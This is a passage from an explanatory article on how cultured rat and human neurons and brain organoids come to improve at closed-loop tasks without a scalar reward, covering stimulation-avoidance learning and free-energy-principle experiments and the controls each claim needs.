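# How cultured biological neural networks are trained without an explicit reward function

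## How neurons in a dish are connected to a task

Neurons can live outside an animal for weeks or months in a dish of nutrient fluid. For about three decades, laboratories have connected such neurons to computers that simulate a simple task, such as hitting a ball or balancing a pole. Electrodes deliver pulses that depend on the state of the task, and software turns the neurons' electrical activity into moves. In several experiments, the moves improved within minutes or hours. A game-playing program usually improves because its learning procedure is designed to increase a numerical reward, but the neurons receive only pulses of current or pauses in the pulses.

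The techniques used in these experiments were developed earlier. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces neuron culture back to 1910, when Ross Granville Harrison showed nerve fibres growing outside the body. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) dates electrode arrays to the 1970s and stem cells made from adult tissue to 2006.

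### Cultures and organoids

A culture is a flat network of living neurons. To make one, a researcher takes a piece of brain, usually cortex from a rodent embryo, separates it into single cells and spreads them over a sticky surface. The cells then put out fibres and form synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Most of the neurons excite their neighbours, but a fifth or more inhibit them, according to *Neural Circuits on a Chip*. Separating the cells destroys the original wiring, so they form a new network.

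Human cultures start from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells, typically from blood or skin, that researchers have reset so that they can become other tissues. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used both mouse and human cells for an experiment with the video game Pong, placing roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human-derived cells on each chip. The mouse cells began firing in synchrony after about ten days. Human cells grown by the slower of two methods took about eighty days to show widespread activity.

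An organoid is a small three-dimensional ball of neural tissue. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues (2024) grew organoids from clumps of mouse embryonic stem cells, which they guided to develop into cortical tissue. By day 30 the tissue contained neurons typical of the upper and deep layers of cortex, along with inhibitory neurons and supporting cells. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) describes such an organoid as smaller than a peppercorn, with up to several million neurons.

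Neither preparation has a body or sense organs. Yaron and colleagues add that cultures lack the brain's natural structure, and that their spontaneous activity can differ from that of an intact brain. One explanation they discuss is that cultures receive so little input that they fall into network-wide bursts of firing.

For training, the most important thing missing from the dish is the dopamine system. In animals, dopamine carries much of the brain's signalling about reward, and the circuits that release it span several brain regions. Robbins and colleagues note that training in a dish often cannot use those circuits. This limit applies to cortical tissue grown alone, since laboratories can also grow dopamine-producing neurons from stem cells. Keith Hengen, a biologist who took no part in the organoid study, told UC Santa Cruz that the tissue has "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue".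 The lack of a body is an anatomical fact, but whether the tissue has goals also depends on what counts as a goal.

### Recording and stimulating

The cells sit on a microelectrode array, a chip that records their electrical activity and stimulates them. When a neuron fires, it produces a brief voltage change called a spike, which a nearby electrode can detect. A pulse sent through an electrode can make nearby neurons fire. Older glass arrays have about 60 electrodes, 200 micrometres apart. The MaxOne chip in the Pong experiment has 26,400, spaced 17.5 micrometres apart, but can record from only 1,024 at a time. Kagan and colleagues sampled those 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second and stimulated the cells through eight. A flat chip mostly reaches the cells lying against it, so the interior of an organoid is largely out of range.

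The recording electrodes also pick up the voltage of the stimulation pulses. Unless the software ignores these pulses, it will count them as neural activity, and a chip with no neurons may seem to respond to the game. Kagan and colleagues suspected this had happened in their pilot work, where control chips performed better than they should have. Their first fix was unreliable, so they instead discarded all motor readings whenever the system sent a stimulation command, which worked much better.

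### One cycle of the loop

In Pong a paddle has to meet a moving ball. With a culture in control, one cycle runs like this:

1. **Task state.** The simulation holds the positions of the ball and the paddle.
2. **Encoding.** Software converts that state into pulses. The choice of electrode represents where the ball is relative to the paddle. The pulse rate represents how near it is, rising from 4 per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.
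3. **Spikes.** The pulses make some neurons fire. Activity spreads through whatever connections the culture has, on top of the firing that goes on anyway.
4. **Decoding.** Every 10 milliseconds the software counts spikes in two groups of electrodes, the "motor regions".
5. **Action.** More activity in one region moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
6. **Feedback.** After a hit or a miss, the software delivers a further pattern of stimulation. Otherwise the cycle starts again from the new positions.

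The experimenter sets the encoding and decoding rules, which are arbitrary with respect to the tissue. Before the game starts, neurons in the "up" region have no particular relation to upward movement. The decoder rescaled each region's activity because uneven activity across the culture would otherwise drive the paddle to one edge. It contained no trained weights, so any learning had to happen in the cells.

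This arrangement is a closed loop, meaning that the cells' activity changes the stimulation they receive next. The activity moves the paddle, which changes the task state and therefore the pulses that encode it. The paddle's hits and misses also trigger the extra feedback. Removing only the extra feedback does not necessarily create an open loop, in which nothing the cells do affects their input.

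### How the connections change

A plasticity rule is the way connections between neurons change with activity. It is a property of the cells that the experimenter does not set. In Donald Hebb's classic statement from 1949, if neuron A repeatedly helps make neuron B fire, A becomes more effective at firing B. *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* credits the neurobiologist Carla Shatz with the popular version, "neurons that fire together wire together". If a pulse at one electrode always fires A, and A sometimes helps to fire B, then under Hebb's rule the same pulse will fire B more often after many repetitions.

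Hebb's wording implies an order, with A firing before B. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity makes the order exact. Bi and Poo (1998), in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, activated the connection between two cultured rat neurons 60 times, once a second, while controlling when the receiving neuron fired. When it fired a few milliseconds after the input arrived, the connection was on average 48% stronger 20 to 30 minutes later. When it fired shortly before the input, the connection was 18% weaker. In symbols,

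Δ*w* = *f*(*t*<sub>receiver</sub> − *t*<sub>input</sub>),

where Δ*w* is the change in the connection's strength and *f* is positive for small positive gaps, negative for small negative ones and close to zero beyond about 20 milliseconds. Nothing in the formula refers to a task. It is also only part of the biology. Bi and Poo found no change in excitatory connections onto inhibitory neurons, and connections that were already strong barely strengthened further.

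Experimenters cannot control when each neuron fires in a culture of a million cells, so many use a cruder method called tetanic stimulation. This is a burst of high-frequency pulses that makes many neurons fire at nearly the same time, and it is known to strengthen or weaken connections. In 1999, Yasuhiko Jimbo and colleagues sent 10 pulses at 20 per second to a single electrode and repeated the burst twenty times at five-second intervals. Afterwards the culture responded more strongly to test pulses at some electrodes and more weakly to test pulses at others, which shows that the same stimulation can strengthen one pathway and weaken another.

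Stimulation may also have no measurable effect. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, tried a range of stimulation protocols on cultures that they had first checked for normal activity. They compared the hour after stimulation with the hour before it. They also compared the two hours before stimulation with each other, to see how much a culture drifts if left alone. In all but one protocol, the change after stimulation was no larger than the drift. The exception had a small effect, and a *Correction* by Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007) attributes it to a protocol that used extra magnesium, which quiets spontaneous bursts. Because cultures drift without stimulation, simple before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence in this field. In 2024, Robbins and colleagues still listed the choice of target neurons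 and the frequency and timing of stimulation as open questions.

### What a reward function is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. At each step the program is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. It then receives a reward *r*, a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. The program's aim is to maximise its expected return, the average long-run total of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

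*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

For pole-balancing, a designer might give a reward of +1 for every moment the pole stays up. A reward of −1 when it falls and 0 otherwise would serve much the same goal.

The number enters the learner through an update. In the simplest case the program keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of how much reward each action brings, and corrects it after each try:

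*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + η[*r* − *Q*(*a*)],

where η sets the size of the correction. Say the estimate for "move up" is 0.5 and η is 0.1. A reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.55, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.45. A program that favours actions with high estimates will now move up more often, or less often. Fuller versions add an estimate of the rewards still to come, but *r* keeps its place in the formula. It also has a fixed sign: more is better, whatever the task.

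The spike-timing rule, by contrast, depends on when two neurons fired and does not include *r*. A biological rule could include it if a chemical such as dopamine scaled the change in each connection according to how well the task had gone. The rule would then be Δ*w* = *r* · *f*(…), with a measure of success inside the learner. The cultures and organoids in these experiments have no dopamine system to supply *r*.

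### Criterion, feedback and plasticity

Reinforcement learning links three things that are separate in a dish of neurons. The **success criterion** is the experimenter's rule for what counts as doing well, such as the paddle meeting the ball. The **feedback signal** is the stimulation, or lack of it, that the cells receive based on how well they meet that criterion. The **plasticity rule** is how the connections between cells change in response to any activity, including activity that follows feedback.

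In a reinforcement-learning program, the designer writes the criterion, the feedback and the update rule so that they fit together. The criterion produces a number, which serves as the feedback, and the update rule adjusts the program to increase that number. In a culture, the experimenter controls only the criterion and the feedback. Nothing about a pulse after a miss marks it as bad, so whether it moves the culture towards more hits depends on how the plasticity rule changes the cells in response. The experimenter has to find a feedback signal that leads to more hits. One proposal, which Kagan and colleagues took from the free-energy principle, is to make the stimulation after a miss unpredictable.

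"Without an explicit reward function" therefore means only that no scalar reward enters the cells' learning rule. Someone still decides what counts as success and writes it into the software. The computer may even keep a numerical score, as in the organoid work, where a reinforcement-learning program chooses which neurons to stimulate. *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* (2025) calls feedback that depends on performance "analogous to reinforcement learning". The analogy fits the experimenter's half of the loop, but extending it to the cells assumes that they learn by reinforcement, which the experiments have to show.

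### Training the tissue or training the readout

Some prominent results with living neurons involve no training of the neurons. They use reservoir computing, which *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) defines as keeping a physical system with rich internal dynamics fixed and training only a simple readout of its activity. The system need not be alive. Researchers have used a bucket of water, where the input makes ripples on the surface and a program is trained to recognise the input from those ripples.

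When cultured neurons are used for reservoir computing, the tissue may change during the experiment, but nothing pushes the change towards the right answer. Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, conclude that all the learning in this set-up takes place in the external linear models. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* presents its open-loop experiment as a study of encoding and decoding, and leaves the question of organoid learning to future closed-loop work. Before accepting a claim that neurons learned a task, it helps to check which part of the system had adjustable weights.

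### The controls a learning claim needs

A score that rises during a session has many possible causes besides learning. Four controls, beyond the check for drift, remove most of them.

The first control is a chip with no cells, only fluid. If its score rises too, the electronics or the game caused the rise, for instance through leaking stimulation pulses. The second is a chip with living cells that do not fire, which tests whether a layer of tissue on the electrodes is enough to produce the effect. Kagan and colleagues used a line of human kidney cells for this. The third is an active culture that receives the task state but no feedback after hits or misses. If it improves as much as the trained cultures, the feedback did not cause their improvement.

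A culture that gets no feedback is an incomplete control because it also receives different stimulation overall, and stimulation changes neurons whether or not it carries information about success. Experimenters can control for this by recording the feedback pulses that one culture receives for its hits and misses, then delivering them on the same schedule to a second culture while it plays. The second culture gets the same pulses, but they are unrelated to its own performance. If only the first culture improves, the connection between its actions and the feedback mattered.

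This control is the most informative of the four and the easiest to leave out. Kagan and colleagues ran versions of the other three. They acknowledged that the statistics of stimulation differed between their conditions, and left tests of stimulation decoupled from the environment to future work. In the organoid study, Robbins and colleagues included a condition that randomised which neurons received the training pulses. This was not a replay, because they still delivered the pulses only when performance had dropped. The comparison therefore tests whether it matters where the pulses go, but not whether they must depend on performance.

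## Cultures trained by switching stimulation off

The simplest feedback an experimenter can give a culture is to stop stimulating it. In *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons*, Shahaf and Marom (2001) trained cultures of 10,000 to 50,000 rat neurons this way. A computer sent a pulse to one electrode every one to three seconds and checked whether neurons at another site fired 40 to 60 milliseconds later. At first they seldom did. When the response appeared, the computer switched the stimulation off for several minutes, then restarted it for the next cycle. After enough cycles, the pulse reliably produced the response.

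The experimenters picked the stimulated site, the responding site and the time window, so nothing about the culture's development had prepared it for that task. They counted how many pulses each cycle took to produce the response, and treated a falling count over successive cycles as learning. The count did not fall when they ran the protocol without the feedback. Eytan (2011), in *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks*, calls this the first demonstration of learning, as opposed to mere plasticity, in networks of living neurons outside the body.

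Shahaf and Marom also set a harder task, in which one group of neurons had to respond more while a second group did not. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2017) reports that every network learned the simple task but only half learned the harder one.

### Repeating the experiment

Other laboratories found the result hard to reproduce. The most detailed attempt is by le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010), in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*. They looked for a stimulating electrode whose pulses usually set off a burst across the whole network, and a recording electrode that responded to about one pulse in ten. They stimulated the culture until the recording electrode had responded to at least two of the last ten pulses, or until ten minutes had passed, and then rested it for five minutes.

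They tried this in 16 experiments. Three cultures had no suitable recording electrode, and in three more experiments the network's response to the pulses faded too quickly to continue. Of the remaining ten, five produced a falling curve, three needed few pulses from the start, and two fluctuated without a trend. The average curve fell significantly, but a fresh culture could not be relied on to produce a falling curve.

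Even in the five curves that fell, the number of pulses dropped for about 14 cycles, rose again around cycle 20 and only later settled at a low level. Shahaf and Marom had published only the first 10 to 12 cycles, too few to show such a rise. Le Feber and colleagues noticed a similar rise near cycle 18 in an average of 16 experiments that Marom and Shahaf published in 2002, where the scale of the graph made it easy to miss. Le Feber's group had also found earlier that the success rate drops when one looks beyond the first ten or so cycles.

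Training changed the cultures' connections. Le Feber and colleagues estimated the strength of each connection from how often a spike at one electrode followed a spike at another. They then calculated an index of change by multiplying the share of connections that had changed by the average size of the change. The index would be 1 if every connection changed by 100%. It was 0.43 after about five hours of training, 0.20 after a similar period of stimulation at random electrodes, and 0.10 without stimulation. The trained cultures averaged 26 days old and the randomly stimulated ones 41, which may explain some of the difference between them. Large changes also appeared in cultures that failed to learn, so such changes are poor evidence that a culture has learned.

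Later researchers kept using the method. *Adaptive enhancement of learning protocol in hippocampal cultured networks* applied it to cells from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and *Learning populations with hubs govern the initiation and propagation of spontaneous bursts* still measured learning by the share of ten pulses that produced the desired response. Eytan, who had worked with Marom on such networks, regarded the original finding as replicated but listed severe limits. As of 2011, no culture had learned an arbitrary sequence involving more than two neurons, or two separate input-output relations at once. Eytan suspected that the cultures were too densely connected for anyone to change one pathway without disturbing most of the others.

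Later work has relaxed that limit a little. Yaron and colleagues cite a 2015 study by le Feber's group in which repeated stimulation left several memory traces in the same culture. It is still easier to produce a lasting trace of a stimulus than a response the experimenter chose in advance. In 2024, Robbins and colleagues wrote that the field had no reliable method for training neural tissue towards a goal.

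### Stimulation as a drive for change

Under Shahaf and Marom's "stimulus regulation principle", stimulation makes the network try out different patterns of connection, and removing it leaves the latest pattern in place. This is similar to jiggling a key until the lock turns, then stopping. Shahaf and Marom did not consider the end of stimulation a reward, because a reward is supposed to strengthen whatever produced it, and in their account the end of stimulation strengthens nothing. Sinapayen and colleagues trace the principle to the psychologists Clark Hull and Edwin Guthrie.

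Sinapayen and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. If removing the stimulus preserves a good configuration, one success should be enough, yet the cultures needed many cycles. And if stimulation keeps altering the connections, the next cycle should destroy that configuration.

Neither objection rules out a looser version of the principle. A network that responds quickly receives few pulses before the rest period and so changes little, while one that responds slowly receives many and changes a lot. Over many cycles, networks should therefore spend more and more time in quick-responding configurations, even if every individual change is random. Le Feber and colleagues suggest something similar, that a culture tends towards a balance between its connections and its activity, and that feedback-dependent stimulation keeps pushing it until it reaches a balance that includes the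 chosen response. Occasional relapses are easier to explain by a search of this kind than by the steady strengthening of a single pathway.

Experiments with dopamine also give some support to the idea that what drives change in a culture can be separate from reward. Eytan reports that a single dose applied to a whole culture produced lasting changes in its connections, and concludes that dopamine seemed to drive change more than it stabilised correct responses. But the dose did not depend on the culture's activity, so the experiment could not show whether well-timed dopamine would work as a reward.

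### Learning by stimulation avoidance

Sinapayen and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism, in which the end of stimulation does strengthen connections. The network settles on activity that makes stimulation stop, which they call "avoidance." Nothing in the model represents stimulation as unpleasant. The mechanism needs only a closed loop and the ordinary spike-timing rule.

Suppose an input neuron connects to two output neurons, A and B, with a strength of 2.5 in each case. The computer stops stimulating the input neuron when A fires, and starts stimulating it when B fires. Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Autopoiesis*, simulate a version of the timing rule that can be written as

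Δ*w* = +0.95<sup>*s*</sup> if the output neuron fires *s* milliseconds after the input neuron,

Δ*w* = −0.95<sup>*s*</sup> if it fires *s* milliseconds before.

A pulse makes the input neuron fire, and neuron A fires 4 milliseconds later, so the connection to A gains 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A's spike also stops the stimulation, so the input neuron stays quiet. Had the pulses continued every 10 milliseconds, the input neuron would have fired again 6 milliseconds after A. This reversed order would have weakened the connection by 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, leaving a net gain of only 0.08.

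B fires spontaneously, and the computer responds by stimulating the input neuron, which fires 4 milliseconds after B. The connection to B loses 0.81.

After three such episodes for each neuron, the connection to A is about 4.94 and the connection to B is 0.06. A pulse to the input neuron now barely affects B but tends to make A fire, which ends the stimulation. The plasticity rule was the same for both neurons, but the computer responded differently to their spikes, and its response determined whether the input neuron fired soon afterwards.

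### Bursts and timing

Sinapayen and colleagues scaled this up in simulations of 100 neurons, 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory. In their version of the selective task, stimulation stopped when at least four of the ten neurons in zone A and fewer than four in zone B fired in the same millisecond. Of 20 networks, 18 learned to end the stimulation quickly. None succeeded without stimulation.

The task was meant to make zone A active and keep zone B quiet, but both zones ended up firing more, at equal rates. They met the criterion only because they fired at different moments. To make the rates differ, the researchers had to add a kind of penalty, briefly stimulating the other excitatory neurons in the network whenever a neuron in zone B fired.

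They also had to suppress bursts. In a network-wide burst, almost all the neurons fire together, so the timing rule cannot distinguish the connections that led to the response from those that were merely active at the time. Adding noise and reducing the number of connections helped, and learning worked best with 20 to 30 connections per neuron. Fewer connections risked leaving no path from input to output, and more probably brought the bursts back. A form of short-term fatigue in the connections also suppressed bursts, even in a fully connected network. Sinapayen and colleagues suspect that bursting explains why half of Shahaf and Marom's cultures failed the selective task. This is plausible, although le Feber and colleagues deliberately chose pulses that triggered bursts and still got learning curves in half their completed experiments.

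In another simulation, a network steered a robot whose sensors stimulated the network near walls. By the end, robots in this closed loop spent 43% of their time near a wall, against 64% for robots whose networks received constant stimulation. The constant stimulation was also much stronger overall, so the researchers tested a third group that received the same average amount as the closed-loop group, regardless of where the robots were. These robots spent more than 80% of their time near walls. In the model, then, learning depended on when stimulation stopped, and the amount of stimulation could not explain the result.

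Making the sensors more sensitive helped only up to a point. Sinapayen and colleagues count this as evidence against the stimulus regulation principle, under which stronger stimulation should drive more change. However, they had built the spike-timing rule into the simulated network, so its behaviour shows that the rule is sufficient for this kind of learning but does not establish whether living cultures learn the same way.

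The stimulation rate is a particular reason for doubt. The worked example depends on pulses arriving every few milliseconds, and the simulation of the selective task delivered 1,000 a second, whereas Shahaf and Marom delivered at most one a second. If a neuron responds 50 milliseconds after a pulse, the next pulse is still almost a second away. The timing rule has little effect beyond about 20 milliseconds, so cancelling that pulse makes almost no difference to the connection. The 50-millisecond delay is also too long for a direct pairing, so the signal must have travelled through a chain of neurons. Slower forms of plasticity might link events this far apart, but the model does not include them. Sinapayen and colleagues list the lower stimulation frequency as an important difference from their simulation but do not work out how it affects the mechanism.

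### Tests on small living cultures

Masumori and colleagues tested the idea on cultures of only 47 to 110 rat neurons, grown on a chip with electrodes dense enough to distinguish individual cells. A virtual robot moved towards a wall, and its sensors triggered stimulation of 2 or 10 input neurons. If more than five of ten output neurons fired within a set window after a pulse, the robot turned round and the stimulation stopped. The researchers chose output neurons that initially responded too weakly to turn the robot. They ran six experiments on three cultures, and repeated the cycle ten times in each experiment.

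The time needed to turn away fell quickly and then stayed low. When the stimulation instead stopped at random, regardless of what the neurons did, the time remained longer and more variable. This is a useful control because neurons selected for weak responses might come to respond more strongly without training, but that change should have appeared in both conditions. The control is also similar to replaying one culture's feedback to another, although random stops do not reproduce the exact timing of the stimulation that a learning culture receives.

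Training was harder with a physical robot. The robot was five centimetres across and drove around a square arena with 60-centimetre sides, while the culture controlled the speed of each wheel. Masumori and colleagues defined success as a drop of at least 30% in the time taken to get away from a wall, and two of five experiments met this criterion. Measuring the change matters because a culture can steer well without learning. Eytan describes a Lego robot, also connected to cultured neurons, that avoided obstacles flawlessly because the researchers had fixed the translation from neural activity to movement in advance.

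### Input that the network cannot control

In all three failed experiments, pulses set off less and less activity in the rest of the culture over time, though the stimulated neurons themselves kept responding as before. The same happened with the virtual robot when stimulation stopped at random, but the response to pulses grew when the culture could control them. Masumori and colleagues infer that the connections leading out of the stimulated neurons had weakened, in effect cutting off the rest of the culture from stimulation it could not stop.

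They could reproduce this in simulation only when the timing rule weakened connections more than it strengthened them. When the two effects were equal, connections from the input neurons grew whether or not the network could control the stimulation. The researchers made weakening slightly stronger and let it act over a longer interval, so that its total effect outweighed strengthening by roughly 26 to 20. Spikes with no consistent order then weakened a connection on average. If the network could stop the stimulation, the connections avoided much of this weakening, as in the example of neuron A, and grew. Without that control, they shrank almost to zero. When weakening was more than twice as strong as strengthening, nearly all the connections disappeared and the network learned nothing.

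Masumori and colleagues propose an ambitious interpretation of this result, in which a network draws a boundary between itself and its surroundings by keeping the inputs it can control as part of the "self" and shutting out the rest. They connect this to autopoiesis, the theory that living things continually produce and maintain their own boundaries.

The results may partly reflect habituation, since neurons often respond less to a repeated stimulus. Eytan notes that cultures initially habituate to pulses at 0.2 to 1 per second, a range that includes the one-per-second stimulation of the virtual-robot experiment. A culture that learns to switch the pulses off receives fewer of them, so it has less to habituate to. The difference between controllable and uncontrollable input could then be partly a difference in the amount of input. Masumori and colleagues discuss this kind of adaptation and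 argue that the decline lasted too long (more than 20 minutes) to be simple fatigue at the synapses. That makes a lasting weakening of connections more likely, but it does not show that the lack of control caused it. Giving both groups the same number of pulses would separate the effect of control from the effect of the amount of stimulation.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. For the three failures, Masumori and colleagues report a p-value of 0.023 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements. With three pairs, that test cannot produce a value below 0.125. The calculation presumably used smaller units, such as individual neurons or stretches of time, and units from the same culture are not independent. The timing problem also recurs in their model of the simplest case, two neurons, which requires about 20 pulses a second for the isolation effect,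 far more than the one per second at which they saw it in living cells. They acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that the condition must be different in larger networks.

A network can reduce the effects of a stimulus by stopping it or shutting it out. *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) adds prediction as a third way. Simulated networks that learned only by the spike-timing rule came to predict a regular sequence of inputs, which then disturbed them less. This makes stimulation avoidance similar to active inference, a theory in which organisms act to bring about the observations they expect. Masumori and colleagues note the similarity and treat external stimulation as a kind of surprise, but they had not yet calculated whether their networks reduce the quantity that they should under the theory.

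## The free-energy principle and cultures that learn without feedback

Masumori and colleagues treated external stimulation as a kind of surprise, a term they borrowed from the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the 2000s. According to this principle, one can describe perception, learning and action in every organism as lowering a single number, variational free energy. Cultures allow an unusually clean test of the principle because the experimenter decides exactly which pulses reach the cells. Takuya Isomura and colleagues have run such tests on cultures of rat neurons that received patterned pulses and no feedback.

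### Surprise and variational free energy

The calculation starts from a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the hidden causes of an observation and to the observation given each cause. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability the model assigns to it. Surprise is zero for an observation that was certain and grows as the observation becomes less likely.

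Suppose a hidden source is on a quarter of the time. An electrode delivers a pulse with probability 0.75 when the source is on and 0.25 when it is off. A pulse can then come about in two ways:

- source on: 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875
- source off: 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

The total probability of a pulse is 0.375, so its surprise is −ln 0.375, or about 0.98.

That sum was easy because there were only two cases. Thirty sources that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations, and adding them all up becomes impractical. Variational free energy gets round the problem with a provisional set of probabilities for the hidden states, *q*(*s*):

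*F* = E<sub>*q*</sub>[ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*)],

where E<sub>*q*</sub> means the average weighted by *q*. Since *p*(*o*, *s*) equals *p*(*s* | *o*) × *p*(*o*), the formula splits into two parts:

*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + E<sub>*q*</sub>[ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*s* | *o*)].

The first part is the surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from the correct probabilities given the observation. The divergence is zero when *q* is exactly right and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. Researchers in this field call *q* a "belief". The word refers to a probability that some physical state, such as a firing rate, can encode, and it does not imply thought.

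Before the pulse, the right belief was 0.25 for "on" and 0.75 for "off". If it stays the same when the pulse arrives, then

*F* = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1875) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.1875) ≈ 0.07 + 1.04 = 1.11.

The two ways of getting a pulse were equally likely, so the correct belief is now 0.5 for each. With that belief, *F* = ln(0.5/0.1875) ≈ 0.98, which equals the surprise. *F* has fallen by 0.13, which was the divergence of the earlier belief from the correct one.

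### Changing beliefs and changing the world

Changing beliefs further cannot bring *F* below 0.98 in this example, because 0.98 is the surprise of the pulse itself, so only a different observation can lower it. If the system can prevent the pulse, it will observe silence, which has a probability of 0.625 under the model and therefore a surprise of 0.47. Yaron and colleagues describe the same two options as updating an internal model to predict the input better, and choosing actions that make its predictions come true.

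Silence is less surprising here only because the model assigns pulses a low probability. If the source were on three quarters of the time, the two figures would swap, and a system that acts to lower surprise would try to keep the pulses coming. Stimulation avoidance, by contrast, predicts that a network will stop the pulses however regular they are.

If the same pattern of pulses always follows a certain act, a system that learns will come to expect the pattern, and its surprise will fall towards zero. If one of eight patterns follows, picked at random, the best possible model gives each a probability of one eighth, so the surprise stays at ln 8, or about 2.08, however long the system learns. A system that lowers surprise by acting should therefore avoid acts that lead to unpredictable input. This is why cultures in the Pong experiment received unpredictable stimulation after a miss. In the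 full theory, a system evaluates actions by the free energy it expects them to lead to, and it also prefers certain observations, since a system that only avoided surprise would do best in a dark, silent room.

### Separating two mixed signals

At a noisy party, a guest can follow one voice although both ears receive a mixture of voices. This is an example of what engineers call blind source separation, which means recovering the original signals from mixtures without examples of the signals on their own. In *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015) tested whether cultures of rat cortex could do this. Each culture was grown from about half a million cells on a chip with 64 electrodes.

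A computer generated two hidden sources, A and B, each of which was randomly on or off every second with equal probability. Thirty-two electrodes converted the sources into pulses. Each of the 16 A electrodes had a 75% chance of copying source A and a 25% chance of copying source B. For the 16 B electrodes, these probabilities were reversed. When only source A was on, about 12 of the A electrodes and 4 of the B electrodes sent a pulse. When both sources were on, all 32 did, and when both were off, none did. A single electrode therefore doesn't reliably indicate which source is on, but a neuron that combines input from many electrodes could distinguish the sources almost every time.

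Each session consisted of 256 seconds of such patterns and 244 seconds of rest. The researchers ran 100 sessions per culture, which took about 14 hours. Nothing the cells did changed the pulses, and they received no feedback signal. The experiments can therefore test inference, meaning whether a culture's activity comes to reflect the hidden causes of its input, but not whether a culture will act to make its input more predictable.

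The researchers counted spikes from 10 to 30 milliseconds after each pulse, which leaves out most of the firing that the current triggers directly. The 23 trained cultures had 1,035 usable electrodes in total. Neurons at 371 of these responded more to source A, and neurons at 345 responded more to source B. These preferences became stronger over the sessions. At one typical electrode, the response to source A remained while the response to source B faded.

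Three comparisons suggest that the change was a lasting change in the synapses and depended on the structure of the input. The drug APV, which blocks the NMDA receptors that many lasting synaptic changes require, greatly reduced the effect. When the researchers mixed the sources 50:50, so that the pulses gave no information about which source was on, four cultures showed no change. Cultures that had only ten sessions, followed by 18 to 24 hours without stimulation, kept part of their new preference. Isomura and colleagues ran many cultures under more than one condition, so the 23 trained cultures and the 37 in the comparison groups came from a total of 27 cultures.

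### The nearest-electrode problem

A neuron can respond more to source A than to source B without separating the two. If it responds only to the nearest electrode, and that is an A electrode, it will respond three times as often to source A, because source A activates that electrode 75% of the time and source B 25%. Most neurons with a preference were near stimulating electrodes, and most neurons elsewhere had no preference. Only a ratio above three shows that a neuron must be combining several inputs. Isomura and colleagues found such ratios at 94 of the 716 electrodes with a preference, or about 13%. The number of electrodes with these ratios rose during training, which is the strongest sign in the 2015 data that some neurons had learned to separate the sources.

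Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, reanalysed the same 23 recordings with a method designed to remove this problem. They used regression to subtract the part of each electrode's activity that the pulses themselves or slow drift could explain, then looked for a remaining response to each source that grew over the sessions. They found such a response, and it disappeared when they replaced the true source sequences with random ones.

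The computer replayed the same 256-second sequence in all 100 sessions, although Isomura and Friston stress that the cultures never received the same pattern twice. The cells could therefore have adapted to those particular patterns. Playing a new sequence from the same two sources at the end of training would show whether the learning carried over to other patterns.

Isomura and Friston also compared the cultures with a simulated ideal observer, a program that received the same pulses and updated its beliefs as the theory prescribes. To estimate the cultures' free energy, they split it into two parts:

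*F* = complexity − accuracy.

Accuracy measures how well the beliefs explain the pulses, and complexity measures how far the beliefs have moved from where they started. Accuracy rose throughout training. Complexity rose at first and then levelled off or fell, as if the cultures had found an adequate explanation and then a simpler one. This result depends partly on the simulation, because the probabilities linking sources to pulses came from the ideal observer, which improves by design. Only the beliefs about which source was on came from the recordings. But the simulation can't explain the whole result, because accuracy fell slightly when the researchers used random sources.

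### Which plasticity rule separates sources

The simplest form of Hebb's rule should have trouble with this problem. When both sources are on, every electrode sends a pulse and nearly all the neurons fire. The rule then strengthens connections between the A and B groups as well as within them, so the two groups merge. Network-wide bursts caused the same difficulty in the simulations of stimulation avoidance.

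In the 2015 recordings, the estimated connections within each group grew, while those between groups tended to weaken. Under the simplest form of Hebb's rule, both would have grown. A modified rule fitted much better. It made learning only 27% as strong when both sources were on as when one was. The cells have no direct access to the sources, but their total activity is clearly higher when both are on. Isomura and colleagues suggest that this higher activity weakens learning, perhaps through inhibitory neurons.

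### Reading a Bayesian model off the recordings

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, made the test harder by predicting what the cultures would do next. Friston was again a co-author. They averaged the neurons that preferred source A into one number, did the same for source B, and fitted a very simple network to the result:

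*x* = sig(*Wo* + *h*).

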